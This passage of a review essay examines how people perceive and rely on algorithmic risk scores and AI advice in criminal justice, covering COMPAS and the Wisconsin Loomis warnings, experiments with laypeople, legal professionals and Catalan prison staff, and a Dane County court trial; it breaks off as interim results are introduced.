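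Green and Chen measured how accurate people thought the tool was and how much they followed it, but did not report whether those who rated it as more accurate also followed it more.

Reliance on the tool varied with the defendant's race. In the Prediction condition, when the tool's estimate was higher than the estimate made without it, its influence was 0.50 for Black defendants and 0.12 for white defendants. Participants saw the same tool and answered the same question throughout, so a general belief about the tool's accuracy cannot explain the difference.

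People also relied more on a tool when its advice appeared less often, even though its accuracy stayed the same. Noti and Chen had 1,096 people make a first estimate for each defendant. One group then always saw the tool's estimate, and its influence on them was 0.32. Another group saw it only when a second model predicted that it would improve on their answer, and its influence was 0.81. Good timing explains little of that difference, because influence was 0.77 in a group that saw the tool's estimate at random moments. People may stop paying attention to advice that always appears, as a score in every defendant's file would.

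### Feedback and people's own accuracy

People also need to know how accurate they are themselves, and without feedback they may be much less accurate than they think. In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020), 645 online participants each predicted whether 50 defendants would reoffend, without advice from an algorithm. Some learned after each answer whether they had been right.

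Feedback made little difference in a set of defendants of whom 48% were arrested again within two years. Participants were right 64% of the time with feedback and 62% without it, close to COMPAS's 65%. In a set where only 11% were arrested again for a violent crime, participants were right 83% of the time with feedback and 60% without it. COMPAS reached 89%, the same accuracy as predicting that nobody would reoffend. Participants without feedback overestimated the risk even though they had repeatedly read the true rate of reoffending. The figures with feedback come from the last 10 of the 50 answers, after participants had had time to learn.

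Judges work in conditions closer to those of the group without feedback. They learn late, if at all, what a released defendant did, and violent offences before trial are rare. A judge could therefore be much less accurate than a tool without finding this out from experience.

Feedback made people less accurate in Green and Chen's experiment. Their Feedback group scored 0.751, about the same as people who never saw the tool. The share of estimates that matched the tool's fell from 43% to an average of 26% after the first answer, and people answered 0% or 100% much more often. Green and Chen think that seeing a yes-or-no outcome led people to treat their own predictions as yes or no.

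Differences in scoring probably explain much of the conflict. Lin and colleagues counted any estimate below 50% as a "no", so lowering an estimate from 20% to 0% did not affect measured accuracy. Under the Brier score, that change raises the error by 0.36 if the defendant reoffends and lowers it by only 0.04 if he does not. Feedback seems to teach people how common an outcome is more readily than how uncertain each case is.

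People can use a stated accuracy well when they can tell how hard a task is. Liang, Sloane and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to the algorithm*, told students that an aid was right 70% of the time and then gave them a mixture of easy and hard items, such as judging which way a cloud of dots was moving. Alone, students were right about 95% of the time on the easy displays and 52% on the hard ones. They used the aid mainly on the hard items, which is calibrated reliance. Difficulty may be harder to recognise in legal cases than in dot displays, because a defendant who will surprise everybody may have an ordinary file.

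Knowing how accurate a rule is doesn't guarantee that people will follow it. Liang and colleagues describe an older experiment by Arkes and others in which people identified honours students from their grades, using a simple rule that was right 70% of the time. Some participants read that people who tried to beat the rule did worse. Most still departed from it, and did so more when they received feedback.

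### When behaviour follows accuracy better than opinion does

People's reliance on a system can also track its accuracy more closely than their stated opinions do. For *Human Response to an AI-Based Decision Support System*, Solans, Beretta and colleagues (2022) built an online game in which players drilled for oil by clicking on squares of a map. Each click revealed how much oil was there, and drilling in forest carried a penalty. An aid of high, medium or low accuracy suggested where to drill. The 435 participants each played three maps, with 25 clicks per map.

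The researchers measured reliance by how close each click was to the suggested square. With the low-accuracy aid, players ignored the suggestions almost from the start, and their clicks were about as far from the suggested squares as random clicks would have been. They clicked closer to the squares suggested by the more accurate aids. In a survey about confidence in the aid and its reliability, median acceptance differed by less than 5 points out of 40 across the three accuracy levels. Many players gave moderate ratings to an aid they had ignored.

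Some versions of the aid were biased because they looked for oil and ignored the cost of drilling in forest, and players knew this. The bias had only a small effect on their scores. When drilling in forest cost little, the median score was 74 with the biased aid and 75 with the unbiased one. When it cost a lot, the medians were 71 and 74. Solans and colleagues regard the response to bias as small and inconsistent.

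Reliance probably followed accuracy so well because players saw the results immediately. A player who took a bad suggestion knew it a second later and could try again two dozen times on the same map. The researchers point out that in criminal justice the consequences of a decision may take years to appear. Still, the game shows that people can act on a difference in accuracy that a survey misses, so similar trust ratings for two legal tools would not prove that lawyers use them in the same way.

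### Advice from a language model

Unlike a risk score, a language model can argue for its answer. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how much a model's record of right or wrong answers affects its persuasiveness. Participants answered 30 questions about science, probability and logic (none about law), then discussed five of them with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which was instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the model was always right, right half the time or always wrong. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's answer.

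In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the final conversation, the adviser persuaded students 95% of the time if it had always been right before, 80% if it had been right half the time, and 61% if it had always been wrong. If students had switched answers at random, the rate would have been about 40%. Most students who had just seen the adviser fail four times in a row therefore still accepted its answer, though they had felt unsure about the final question.

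Students rated the adviser that was right half the time as less accurate than the one that was always right, but they were almost as willing to follow it. On a scale from 1 to 7 for how often the adviser had been wrong, they gave the always-right adviser 3.0, the half-right one 4.6 and the always-wrong one 5.6. Their ratings of how likely they would be to follow its advice in a real situation were 4.1, 3.9 and 2.5, respectively.

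Jones and colleagues report that when people learned the correct answers, a consistently right model persuaded them 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21%. When they did not learn the answers, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the researchers found no reliable advantage for the model that had been right. Without feedback, people did not learn to doubt a model that was wrong in all four conversations, even though those conversations included questions on which they had felt most confident.

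Someone who asks a chatbot whether a landlord may keep a deposit is usually in this second position, because nobody tells them whether the answer was right. The experiment may exaggerate the danger to them, since GPT-4.5 was told to persuade and allowed to state falsehoods, while a commercial legal tool is wrong only by accident. However, the students had read that the adviser might not always be correct and that they should think critically, which is roughly the warning that chatbots display. In a later experiment with feedback, language models persuaded people 83% of the time, compared with 65% for human advisers, and a good record helped the models more than it helped the humans.

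## Experiments with the warnings that Wisconsin requires

The Wisconsin Supreme Court's decision in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) requires written warnings to accompany COMPAS scores. The warnings rest on the assumption that a judge who knows a tool's limits will use it better. Researchers have since tested this assumption on laypeople, using bail cases and predictions of reoffending.

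### The challenge to COMPAS

Prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty only to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report for his sentencing included a COMPAS assessment that rated him high on pretrial risk, general reoffending and violent reoffending. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record under earlier supervision and the risk scores. The two sentences came to eleven years, six of them in confinement.

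Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. He argued that he could not check the score's accuracy because the developer, Northpointe, treats its method as a trade secret. He also objected that COMPAS takes gender into account and that it describes groups, while the law entitled him to an individual sentence. The Supreme Court rejected each argument. It reasoned that Loomis could check the 21 questions and answers listed in the COMPAS report and argue that other facts showed the score was wrong. It added that the score was only one factor among several and that taking gender into account made the tool more accurate.

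Judges may therefore consider a COMPAS score when deciding whether to divert a low-risk offender from prison, whether someone can live safely under supervision, and what conditions to set. They may not use it to decide whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, and it cannot be the deciding factor on supervision. They must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. The permitted and prohibited uses are hard to separate in practice, because a decision about diverting an offender from prison is also a decision about whether to send him there.

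In a separate opinion, Chief Justice Roggensack wrote that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it, using "rely" to mean "depend." Researchers would say that a judge whose assessment moves even a tenth of the way towards a score has relied on it a little. She did not specify how much weight would amount to dependence.

### The five warnings

The sentencing report must list these limits and add five warnings. Most of them give a judge little help with the score in front of her:

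| Warning | What a judge can infer about a particular score |
|---|---|
| The developer keeps secret how it weighs the factors | Nothing |
| Scores rest on group data and cannot identify a particular high-risk person | Nothing about who in the group will reoffend |
| Some studies question whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk | A minority defendant's score may be too high |
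| COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has yet completed a validation study for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring | The score may be too high or too low |
| COMPAS was meant for corrections staff, not for sentencing | The score may not answer the judge's question |

The warning about minority offenders partly reflects an analysis by the news organisation ProPublica. ProPublica found that among defendants who did not go on to commit crimes, COMPAS labelled Black defendants as future criminals at twice the rate of white defendants. Northpointe disputed the analysis.

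None of the warnings gives an accuracy figure, although the court had several. Its opinion cites a California study that found a value of 0.70 for the general reoffending scale, and a research summary with validity scores from 0.50 to 0.73. The justices wrote that they were in no position to judge the science. In a separate opinion, Justice Abrahamson wrote that the court had repeatedly asked the lawyers how COMPAS works and received few answers. She thought the court should have accepted Northpointe's offer to file a brief.

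The court expected the warnings to stop judges from giving scores too much weight. It also expected judges to use discretion with each defendant, much as corrections staff should disregard a score that conflicts with other facts. Wisconsin's corrections department predicts that its staff will disagree with the tool in about 10% of cases. A warning could make judges rely less on scores in general, or less on the wrong ones in particular. Only the second effect is sure to improve decisions, because relying less on all scores could make decisions worse if the tool is more accurate than the judge.

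The case itself did not test the warnings, because the sentencing judge had not seen them. He later said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score, and the Supreme Court accepted this. But he was judging his own reliance on the score while deciding whether to reopen his own sentence.

Critics doubted that warnings would be enough. EPIC's *Wisconsin Supreme Court Upholds Use of Sentencing Algorithms, But Recognizes Risks* (2016) quotes the law professor Danielle Citron, who said that people tend to rely on automated decisions even when they suspect a malfunction. Partnership on AI's *Requirement 3* raises the concern that judges may stop noticing a long disclosure that appears in every report. It also criticises the warnings for not explaining how judges should interpret the tool's limits.

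### How far advice moves people without the warnings

*Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance* (Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi, 2019) measured how much people rely on a computer program's predictions, which provides a baseline for judging whether a warning reduces that reliance. The researchers described 50 real defendants from Broward County, Florida, to 103 Americans, most of whom had served on a jury. Participants predicted whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years, saw the program's prediction, and answered again. The researchers had built the program from the county's data, with an accuracy close to that of COMPAS, and told participants that it was right for 68% of defendants.

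Participants changed only 390 of their 5,150 answers (7.6%). Their initial answers matched the program's 72% of the time, which left limited room for change, but they switched to the program's answer in only 340 of the 1,458 cases (23%) where the two differed. Their accuracy rose from 60.2% to 61.6%, still well below the program's.

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues conclude that advice had a stronger effect when the program predicted that a defendant would not reoffend. But among participants who disagreed with the program, this advice was if anything less persuasive than a prediction of reoffending. It changed more answers, but participants had also disagreed with it far more often. By the paper's counts, advice reduced the 1,149 disagreements with predictions of no reoffending by 18%, and the 309 disagreements with predictions of reoffending by 26%.

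The researchers then tried to increase reliance on the program, using groups of 20 people. Telling participants after each case what the defendant had done left the rate of changed answers about the same. Paying them 20p for each correct prediction and deducting 20p for each wrong one made no detectable difference either. When the researchers paid people for agreeing with the program, the share of changed answers rose by six to eight percentage points, roughly doubling. This fits the earlier calculation about blame, in which a penalty for overriding a system changes behaviour without changing perceived accuracy. However, the groups were too small to rule out moderate effects. For the accuracy payment, the margin of error was nearly four percentage points either way, which is half the original rate of changed answers.

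The modest accuracy figure of 68% may have discouraged people from following the advice. The researchers acknowledge this but reply that Wisconsin requires judges to receive such information. However, the five warnings contain no accuracy figure, so these participants knew more about the program's average accuracy than a Wisconsin judge would learn about COMPAS from the warnings.

### What the warnings changed

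Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021), in *Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations*, tested the warnings themselves on 878 American laypeople with jury experience. They used fifty past cases in which they knew whether the defendant had reoffended within two years, and asked participants whether they would grant bail. The main results appear in Max Planck Law's *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations*, a summary of the study:

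| What participants received | Result |
|---|---|
| The Wisconsin warnings | Estimates of risk and confidence changed, but bail decisions did not |
| Warnings in plain language | Essentially the same |
| Plain warnings plus the machine's low accuracy | Essentially the same |
| The Wisconsin warnings, with no decision before seeing the machine's prediction | Bail decisions still did not change |
| A larger share of violent cases, with predictions of either general or violent crime | No change in the results |
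| Feedback on outcomes and payment for being right | A small, weakly significant effect |
| Feedback, payment and strong graphical warnings | Participants followed the advice less, especially where it was closer to the truth |

The variations make several explanations less likely. Plain wording did not help, which suggests that legal language was not the obstacle. Stating the machine's low accuracy made no difference, which suggests that the problem was not a failure to realise it was often wrong. The warnings also had no effect on bail when participants had given no earlier answer, so reluctance to abandon an earlier answer is a less likely explanation too.

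The warnings also did not make participants better at identifying the defendants who reoffended. The graphical warnings reduced reliance on the algorithm, as the court wanted, but in cases where participants should have relied on it. Similarly, in the face-matching experiment by Barragan and colleagues, people who had read an accuracy figure overruled the algorithm mainly when it was right.

Max Planck Law reports the direction of these results but not their size, so the warnings may have had an effect on bail that was too small for the experiment to detect. The change in risk estimates is also only indirect evidence about perceived accuracy. People who think a machine is less reliable should give its prediction less weight, but a page of warnings could also make them more hesitant about the whole task.

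A separate experiment tested part of the Wisconsin text on 225 American Mechanical Turk workers. Each participant predicted whether 40 defendants from Broward County would commit another crime within two years. One group of 75 saw only a short profile of each defendant, another also saw the COMPAS score, and a third saw the score with the warning about minority offenders. Participants earned a dollar, plus two more if they were right more than 65% of the time.

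| Group | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Profile only | 54.2% |
| Profile and COMPAS score | 51.0% |
| Profile, score and warning | 53.5% |

Neither the score nor the warning made a statistically significant difference to participants' accuracy, and COMPAS alone was right 65% of the time. When the researchers asked participants how they had used the scores, nobody mentioned the warning. The warning may still have reduced reliance on the scores, which the comparison of accuracy can't establish, because a person can follow a tool less often and be right just as often.

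In a follow-up with the same defendants and no warning, the researchers added three points to every COMPAS score for one group and subtracted three for another, keeping the scores between 0 and 10. The group that saw the higher scores gave defendants an average risk rating of 5.96, compared with 3.88 from the group that saw the lower ones. The scores influenced people when they rated risk on a scale, even though seeing real scores had not made yes-or-no predictions more accurate.

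### Why a belief can change and the decision stay the same

Participants in these experiments could only grant or refuse bail, so a change in a participant's estimate of risk could change her decision only if it crossed the point at which she would refuse bail. Suppose she would refuse bail at a 50% chance of reoffending. She puts a defendant's risk at 30%, then learns that the machine predicts he will reoffend. She raises her estimate to 42% without a warning, but only to 36% with one. The warning halves the machine's effect on her estimate, but she grants bail either way.

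If someone grants bail only when her estimate of the risk of reoffending is below a threshold, the warning would change her decision only for defendants near that threshold. If her estimates were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, a shift of six points would change about six decisions in a hundred. A threshold can therefore make an effect on decisions much harder to detect than an effect on estimates, but it would not remove the effect. Changes in opposite directions can also cancel out in the overall bail rate, because a warning leads to more releases when it weakens the influence of a prediction of reoffending, and to fewer when it weakens the influence of a prediction of no reoffending.

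The content of the warnings is a separate problem. Take the judge from the earlier example, who is right 65% of the time and believes that a system with independent errors is right 75% of the time. A warning lowers her belief about the system to 68%. When the two disagree, the chance that the system is right is now

(0.68 × 0.35) / (0.68 × 0.35 + 0.32 × 0.65) ≈ 0.53

She should still follow it, so her opinion of the system has fallen without changing what she does. If the warning had lowered her belief to 60%, she should have stopped following the system whenever it contradicted her, including when it was right. To rely on it selectively, she needs to know which scores are likely to be wrong, and she can't learn that from an average accuracy figure. General court guidance on language models may have the same weakness.

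This could partly explain why the graphical warnings did the most harm where the advice was good. If people follow good advice 30% of the time and bad advice 20% of the time, a warning that halves both rates lowers the first by 15 percentage points and the second by 10. This explanation requires people to have followed good advice somewhat more often than bad before the warning, and in Green and Chen's experiment they did not. The participants who saw the graphical warnings also received feedback and payment, which may have contributed to the result.

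Changing the consequences of mistakes can affect decisions more directly, because it moves the decision threshold. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) found that lenient recommendations from an algorithm increased lenient decisions by real bail judges by 30–40% in marginal cases. The results are consistent with the recommendations reducing the consequences judges face for mistakes. The Minneapolis Fed explains that a recommendation links a prediction to an action, such as setting money bail for one group of defendants and not for another. The Wisconsin warnings concern the prediction and do not protect a judge who departs from it and turns out to be wrong.

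### Laypeople in place of judges

The main objection to these experiments is that the participants were not judges. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues reply that judges would differ in their experience of risk scores, the kinds of cases they handle and local attitudes to bail, which could distort the results. They add that their participants predicted reoffending about as well as those in earlier research, and that most had served as jurors.

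The first part of this reply is weak. Random assignment would balance differences between judges just as it does between laypeople, if enough judges took part. And if experience changes how people respond to a warning, an experiment on people without that experience will not show the change.

Research on anchoring, the tendency of estimates to move toward a number seen beforehand, offers a better reason to think that the results might carry over. Northcraft and Neale found in 1987 that a high asking price raised estate agents' valuations of a house almost as much as it raised students'. Professionals are evidently also influenced by a number they have just seen, though their experience may still affect how they respond to a warning about it.

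Judges could respond to the warnings more than laypeople did, because the warnings come from a court whose rulings bind them and because they must justify the sentence on other grounds. They could also respond less, because they see the same text in case after case, while participants saw it in a single session.

The task also differed from the one in *Loomis*, which concerned sentencing. Participants decided on bail or predicted reoffending. Some of the decisions for which Wisconsin judges may use COMPAS are matters of degree, such as how often someone on probation must report to an officer. A warning that slightly lowers a judge's estimate of risk could change a reporting schedule even if it would not change a bail decision.

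## Experiments with lawyers, police and other legal professionals

Legal professionals may respond to AI advice differently from laypeople because they know the work and may have used similar tools in real cases. Kennedy and colleagues tested this in three experiments with 1,019 Americans who had experience in law or law enforcement, and a study in Catalonia compared prison professionals with online workers. Both studies measured reliance, but participants did not rate how accurate they thought the system was, so the evidence on perceived accuracy comes mostly from what they wrote or said afterwards.

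### Who took part

A survey company recruited the Americans between 14 October and 12 November 2022, and each person took part in all three experiments. About 42% were or had been lawyers or law students, 31% paralegals, 29% in law enforcement, and 22% had held other legal jobs. The shares add up to more than 100% because some people had held several roles. Only about 29 people (2.8%) had been judges.

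The sample may include people who have never worked on a criminal case, because Kennedy and colleagues found it too expensive to survey narrower groups. They also didn't screen respondents for experience with algorithms. The survey closed less than three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it can't show how professionals have responded to language models since then.

### Forecasts of reoffending

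In the first experiment, participants read short profiles of eight defendants from Broward County, Florida. Each profile gave the defendant's sex, age, current charge, past convictions and juvenile charges. To avoid obvious cases, the researchers used only defendants with COMPAS scores from 3 to 8. Participants estimated the chance that each defendant would commit another felony within two years. They then read some advice and could revise their estimate.

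The advice about a defendant was the same number for everyone, but chance decided which source participants read that it came from:

- a survey of 286 people like them;
- a judge with more than ten years' experience of criminal cases;
- an algorithm that computer scientists and criminal justice researchers had developed from thousands of past defendants' records.

Whatever the source of the advice, 79% of people gave it less than half weight, staying closer to their own first estimate. People gave the judge's advice about 12% more weight than the survey's, and the algorithm's advice 6% more weight than the judge's. Both differences were statistically significant.

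The preference for the algorithm over the judge was small, and it depends on the measure. Kennedy and colleagues also calculated how far each final estimate was from the advice. On average, people ended up six points further from the survey's advice than from the judge's, and about one point closer to the algorithm's than to the judge's, though the latter difference was not significant. The two measures can give different results because the weight of advice is a proportion. A lawyer who moves from 68% to 69% after advice of 70% gives it a weight of 0.5, as does one who moves from 30% to 50%, although the first lawyer's forecast has hardly changed. It is safer to conclude that professionals relied on the algorithm and the judge about equally than that they relied more on the algorithm.

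Even that conclusion differs from what Logg and colleagues found with national security professionals, who gave little weight to advice however it was labelled. Those professionals were forecasting events in their own field. Many of Kennedy's participants probably had no special experience of predicting who would reoffend, so they may have had less reason to prefer their own estimates.

Police, paralegals and lawyers did not differ detectably. This comparison excluded judges because there were too few of them. An experiment on judges alone would need about 390 judges per source of advice to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.06, assuming their average weights had a standard deviation of 0.3.

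### Professionals and the public

Kennedy, Waggoner and Ward (2019), in *Trust in Public Policy Algorithms*, ran similar experiments on the general public. The 2025 study reused their design, which allows a rough comparison:

| Forecasts of reoffending | Legal professionals | General public |
|---|---|---|
| Gave advice less than half weight | 79% | 72% |
| Extra weight for the judge over the survey | 12% | 7% |
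| Extra weight for the algorithm over the judge | 6% | 6% |
| Final estimate further from the survey's advice than from the judge's | 6 points | 3.5 points |
| Final estimate closer to the algorithm's advice than to the judge's | 1 point (not significant) | 2 points |

Professionals were slightly more attached to their own estimates than the public and had a lower opinion of the survey, but they favoured the algorithm over the judge by about as much. The two samples come from separate studies, so some of the differences may be due to recruitment or timing.

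One of the experiments on the public came close to testing the effect of stated accuracy. Kennedy, Waggoner and Ward found that people trusted algorithms more than other sources of advice, even when told that humans were just as good at the task. If people had believed this and cared only about accuracy, they would have had no reason to favour the algorithm. They may have doubted the statement, or liked algorithms for another reason, such as a belief that they are impartial. This comparison did not vary how good either was said to be, so it can't show how much more trust a higher accuracy figure would produce.

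The same researchers ran a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between invented options with randomly varied characteristics, to show which characteristics affect their choices. Several characteristics that concern scholars mattered little to the public. *Big Data and Trust in Public Policy Automation* also used a conjoint experiment, asked people directly which characteristics mattered, and tracked what they clicked on. In most of these tests, the size of the data and the number of features the algorithm learned from mattered to participants. They also strongly favoured open code and a human at the point of decision.

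In the experiment on professionals, the description of the algorithm mentioned "thousands of past defendant records", which participants could easily have taken as a sign of accuracy. The algorithm's slight advantage over the judge may therefore have come from a belief that it was more accurate. Testing this would have required asking participants how often they expected each source to be right. The amount of data is also a poor guide to accuracy, since a model trained on a huge number of cases can still predict badly if the outcome is hard to predict.

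### What participants wrote and what they did

After the forecasts, participants explained in their own words why they had or had not trusted the advice. The few who trusted the algorithm mostly cited its accuracy, but Kennedy and colleagues also looked up how much some of the participants had relied on its forecasts:

| What the participant wrote about the algorithm | Weight the participant gave it |
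|---|---|
| "I have no idea what it's calculating" | 4.5% more than other sources received |
| Did not think its forecasts were right | 29% more than average |
| "Algorithms aren't super reliable for human behaviors" | 57% more than average |
| "I mostly trusted the algorithm" | 10% less than average |
| "I trusted all of it" | 10% less than average |
| "Algorithms are good" | None |

The participant who doubted that algorithms were reliable adopted the algorithm's forecasts completely, a weight of 1. The average weight was about 0.43 if the percentages are points on the scale from 0 to 1, as they seem to be. On that reading, the person who "trusted all of it" moved only about a third of the way towards the algorithm's forecasts.

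Some of these apparently contradictory pairings make sense if participants were comparing the algorithm with themselves. A paralegal who thinks an algorithm is unreliable might still follow it if she trusts her own guess even less. The participant who called algorithms good but ignored this one reported relying on "previous experience within the judicial system". Another, who was advised by the experienced judge, pointed to almost 40 years of practising law and mentioned a current judge who "was in diapers when I passed the bar". The survey can't test this explanation because it did not ask participants to rate their own accuracy.

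Participants also had different kinds of doubts about the algorithm. Some wanted to know what data it used and how its developers had built it, and without that information they had reason to be unsure how accurate it was. Others argued that no algorithm could predict behaviour as irrational as crime. But if crime is that unpredictable, their own forecasts should be less accurate too, so this argument gives them no reason to prefer their own estimates.

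A handful of quotations can't establish how closely stated trust and reliance are related. About 340 people would have seen the algorithm's advice if random assignment split the sample evenly. If stated trust and weight of advice both followed a bell curve and had a strong correlation of 0.7, about a quarter of that group, or some 85 people, would still be above average on one and below average on the other. Kennedy and colleagues could therefore have found all six examples even if the link were strong. They cite earlier research on computer systems in which ratings of trust had surprisingly little correlation with use, but they don't report the correlation for their own participants.

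What people said about trust also depended on the question. When explaining their forecasts, they were slightly more positive about the algorithm's advice than about the judge's or the survey's, and the algorithm attracted both the most positive and the most negative comments. When asked at the end of the survey about the growing use of algorithms in sentencing and bail decisions, they made more negative comments than positive ones, objecting that algorithms lack human judgement and empathy. A participant could raise this objection and still think the forecasts were good, because it concerns what a court should do rather than how often an algorithm is right.

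### Search warrants

In the second experiment, participants imagined they were a judge deciding whether to issue a warrant to search a robbery suspect's home. The evidence was an identification by an anonymous informant who had seen footage of the crime on television, an eyewitness who had looked through police photographs, or a facial recognition program that had analysed the footage. Participants rated on a five-point scale how likely they would be to issue the warrant.

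Overall, 48% said they were likely to issue it and 42% said they were unlikely to. The scale for support ran from 0 to 100 in steps of 25. Average support was about five points higher, or a fifth of a step, when the identification came from the program or the eyewitness than when it came from the informant. The program and the eyewitness had almost identical effects.

Facial recognition thus did as well as an eyewitness, but that is a low standard. Kennedy and colleagues note that picking suspects from police photographs is problematic because witnesses feel they have to choose somebody. The experiment also had no version of the case without an identification, so it can't show how much support the program's match added.

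Only this experiment, of the three, gave a number for the source's reliability. All three sources were "75% (probable) sure" that they recognised the suspect. That figure is confidence in one match, and a program that reports 75% confidence may be right more or less than 75% of the time. Still, if participants had taken the number at face value, the source should have made no difference. They seem to have believed the informant's 75% slightly less than the others'.

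Some participants thought highly of the technology, writing that facial recognition "don't lie" or is "insanely good now". Others worried about racial bias or wanted more evidence, yet many of them said that they would probably issue the warrant too. Their doubts may be consistent with that decision, because a search warrant requires only probable cause, a much lower standard than proof of guilt. A lawyer who mentally reduces the program's 75% to 60% distrusts it, but may think that 60% is enough for a search. As with the bail decisions in the experiments on the Wisconsin warnings, a belief can change without changing enough to alter the decision.

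### Sentence length

The third experiment involved a tool that participants were unlikely to have encountered. They read about a defendant with no criminal record who had pleaded guilty to conspiring to transport cocaine. The state's guidelines suggested 5 to 15 years, though the judge could go outside that range. Participants then read that the defendant was at low risk of reoffending and that a two-year sentence was appropriate, according to the prosecutors, an experienced judge, a probation officer, or an algorithm developed by judges and computer scientists. They chose a sentence between 1 and 20 years.

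People stayed closest to the recommended sentence when the recommendation came from the probation officer or the prosecutors. Their sentences were significantly further from it when it came from the algorithm or the judge, and the results for those two were similar.

Kennedy and colleagues suggest three explanations. People may accept an algorithm's forecasts but not its decisions about punishment, or they may distrust the algorithm because courts do not yet use such tools. Neither explains why participants resisted the judge's advice just as much. The third is that people give more credit to advice that goes against the adviser's usual interests. A prosecutor who asks for two years when the guidelines start at five presumably has a good reason. This fits the prosecutors' influence, and it could fit the probation officer's if participants also saw that officer as on the prosecution's side.

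These results do not show that participants thought the algorithm was less accurate. The recommended sentence was three years below the guidelines, and a lawyer could reject it for that reason while accepting that the defendant was low-risk. When asked to explain their sentences, participants mostly cited the facts of the case, the defendant's record and the guidelines, and rarely mentioned algorithms.

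### Prison professionals in Catalonia

Portela, Castillo and colleagues (2022), in *A Comparative User Study of Human Predictions in Algorithm-Supported Recidivism Risk Assessment*, tested people whose work is closer to predicting reoffending. Catalonia's prisons have used the tool RisCanvi since 2010. Staff usually complete its 43 items every six months from records and interviews, and a team then uses the resulting scores to help make a decision. The researchers built a slightly more accurate version of the score for violent reoffending, with an AUC of 0.76 compared with 0.72 for the original.

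The participants were 393 online workers and 54 people with relevant training. The trained group consisted of 25 students or professionals in data science, 4 criminology students, and 25 professionals in fields such as psychology, criminology and social work, some of whom used RisCanvi in their jobs. These professionals were not judges or lawyers, but their reports go to judges.

Each participant assessed 11 cases based on real prisoners, of whom three had reoffended. Most gave a first estimate, saw the tool's, and could then revise their own, while control groups of online workers never saw the tool's estimate. The clearest improvement came when participants used percentages. On these cases, the tool alone had an AUC of 0.75:

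| Group | AUC of first estimates | AUC after seeing the tool's |
|---|---|---|
| Online workers, no tool | 0.65 | – |
| Online workers | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Data science students | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Data science professionals | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Professionals in psychology, criminology and social work | 0.64 | 0.77 |

The table leaves out the criminology students because there were too few of them for a meaningful average. On their own, the professionals in the last row did no better than online workers in the control group, but with the tool they did about as well as the tool itself. When the researchers showed risk on a relative scale from 0 to 10 instead of as a percentage, these professionals improved only from 0.64 to 0.67.

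The professionals' improvement may be smaller than it looks. Each participant ranked 24 pairs, made from three reoffenders and eight others, so a rise from 0.64 to 0.77 means getting about three more pairs right, in a group of at most 25 people. The online workers who saw the tool also started out worse than the control group, though that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08). If people put less effort into a first answer when they know help is coming, part of the improvement only makes up for that lower effort. The professionals had no control group of their own, so it is unclear how much of their improvement has this cause.

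Professionals changed their answers more often than laypeople. Experts in crime and prisons revised 37% of their estimates, online workers 26% and data scientists 13%, though these figures are hard to reconcile with the overall rate of 20% that the paper also gives. The experts and the data scientists were about equally confident in their first estimates, so confidence doesn't explain the pattern. Familiarity with the tool might. In later group discussions, some of the prison professionals thought they had used the same RisCanvi as at work, although the introduction had said otherwise. Their reliance may therefore have been based on years of experience with a different version.

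Participants became more accurate with the tool but no more willing to let it decide. Before and after the task, they chose one of five levels of automation, from 1 (an expert decides alone) to 5 (the computer decides alone). Among the 54 people with relevant training, the average fell very slightly, from 2.75 to 2.68 for those who saw percentages and from 3.11 to 3.05 for those who saw scores. Portela and colleagues write that the preferred level fell in every group except the controls, but in their figures it also fell in one of the two control groups, from 2.82 to 2.59. That group had never seen the tool's estimates, so something else must have lowered their preference.

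Better results unsurprisingly did not make people want more automation, because nobody told them their results had improved. They learned the outcomes of three practice cases, but not of the 11 that counted. Even someone who knew the tool had helped might want an expert to stay in charge. Nearly half of the experts in crime and prisons chose the middle level of automation, at which the computer suggests an answer and the expert can give a different one.

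In the group discussions, professionals also said that when they fill in RisCanvi at work, they sometimes raise one item and lower another so that the final score matches the risk they consider appropriate. The measures of reliance above miss this influence, because a psychologist who adjusts the score to fit her own judgement appears to agree with the tool. The judge who later reads the score may mistake it for independent evidence. Some of the psychologists worried that judges would disregard their reports in favour of the score, which would give psychologists a reason to adjust it even if they thought the tool was accurate.

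### Real defendants

In these experiments, no one was jailed because of a participant's answer, and participants did not have to defend their decisions in public. Judges also know more about a defendant than a one-paragraph profile can provide, so advice adds less. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) examined whether the Public Safety Assessment helps people make better decisions about release before trial. According to Kennedy and colleagues, the study found that the tool had "little impact" on the judge's decisions. Professionals who move almost halfway towards an algorithm's forecast in a survey may therefore change few of their decisions in court, especially if the algorithm usually recommends what they would have done anyway.

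## How judges follow and override risk scores in real courts

Court records show what a judge decided after receiving a risk score and whether a released defendant missed court or was arrested again. With a suitable comparison, researchers can determine whether the score changed the decision and whether overrides improved the results. The records do not include the judge's opinion of the score, so they do not show how accurate the judge thought it was.

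### The Dane County experiment

Imai and colleagues tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in Dane County, Wisconsin, by showing judges its scores in only some cases. A court employee numbered the cases as they arrived, and a computer calculated the PSA for each, but the judge received it only if a digit of the case number was even (Imai, 2024, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, a talk about the experiment). A formula turned the scores into a recommendation of either cash bail or a signature bond, which lets a defendant go without depositing money. Judges could ignore the recommendation, and they also had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest. The defence lawyer sometimes told them about the defendant's job and family.

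A paper with the same title by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analyses 1,891 of these cases, about 40% of the total, and describes the results as interim. Its counts give these rates:

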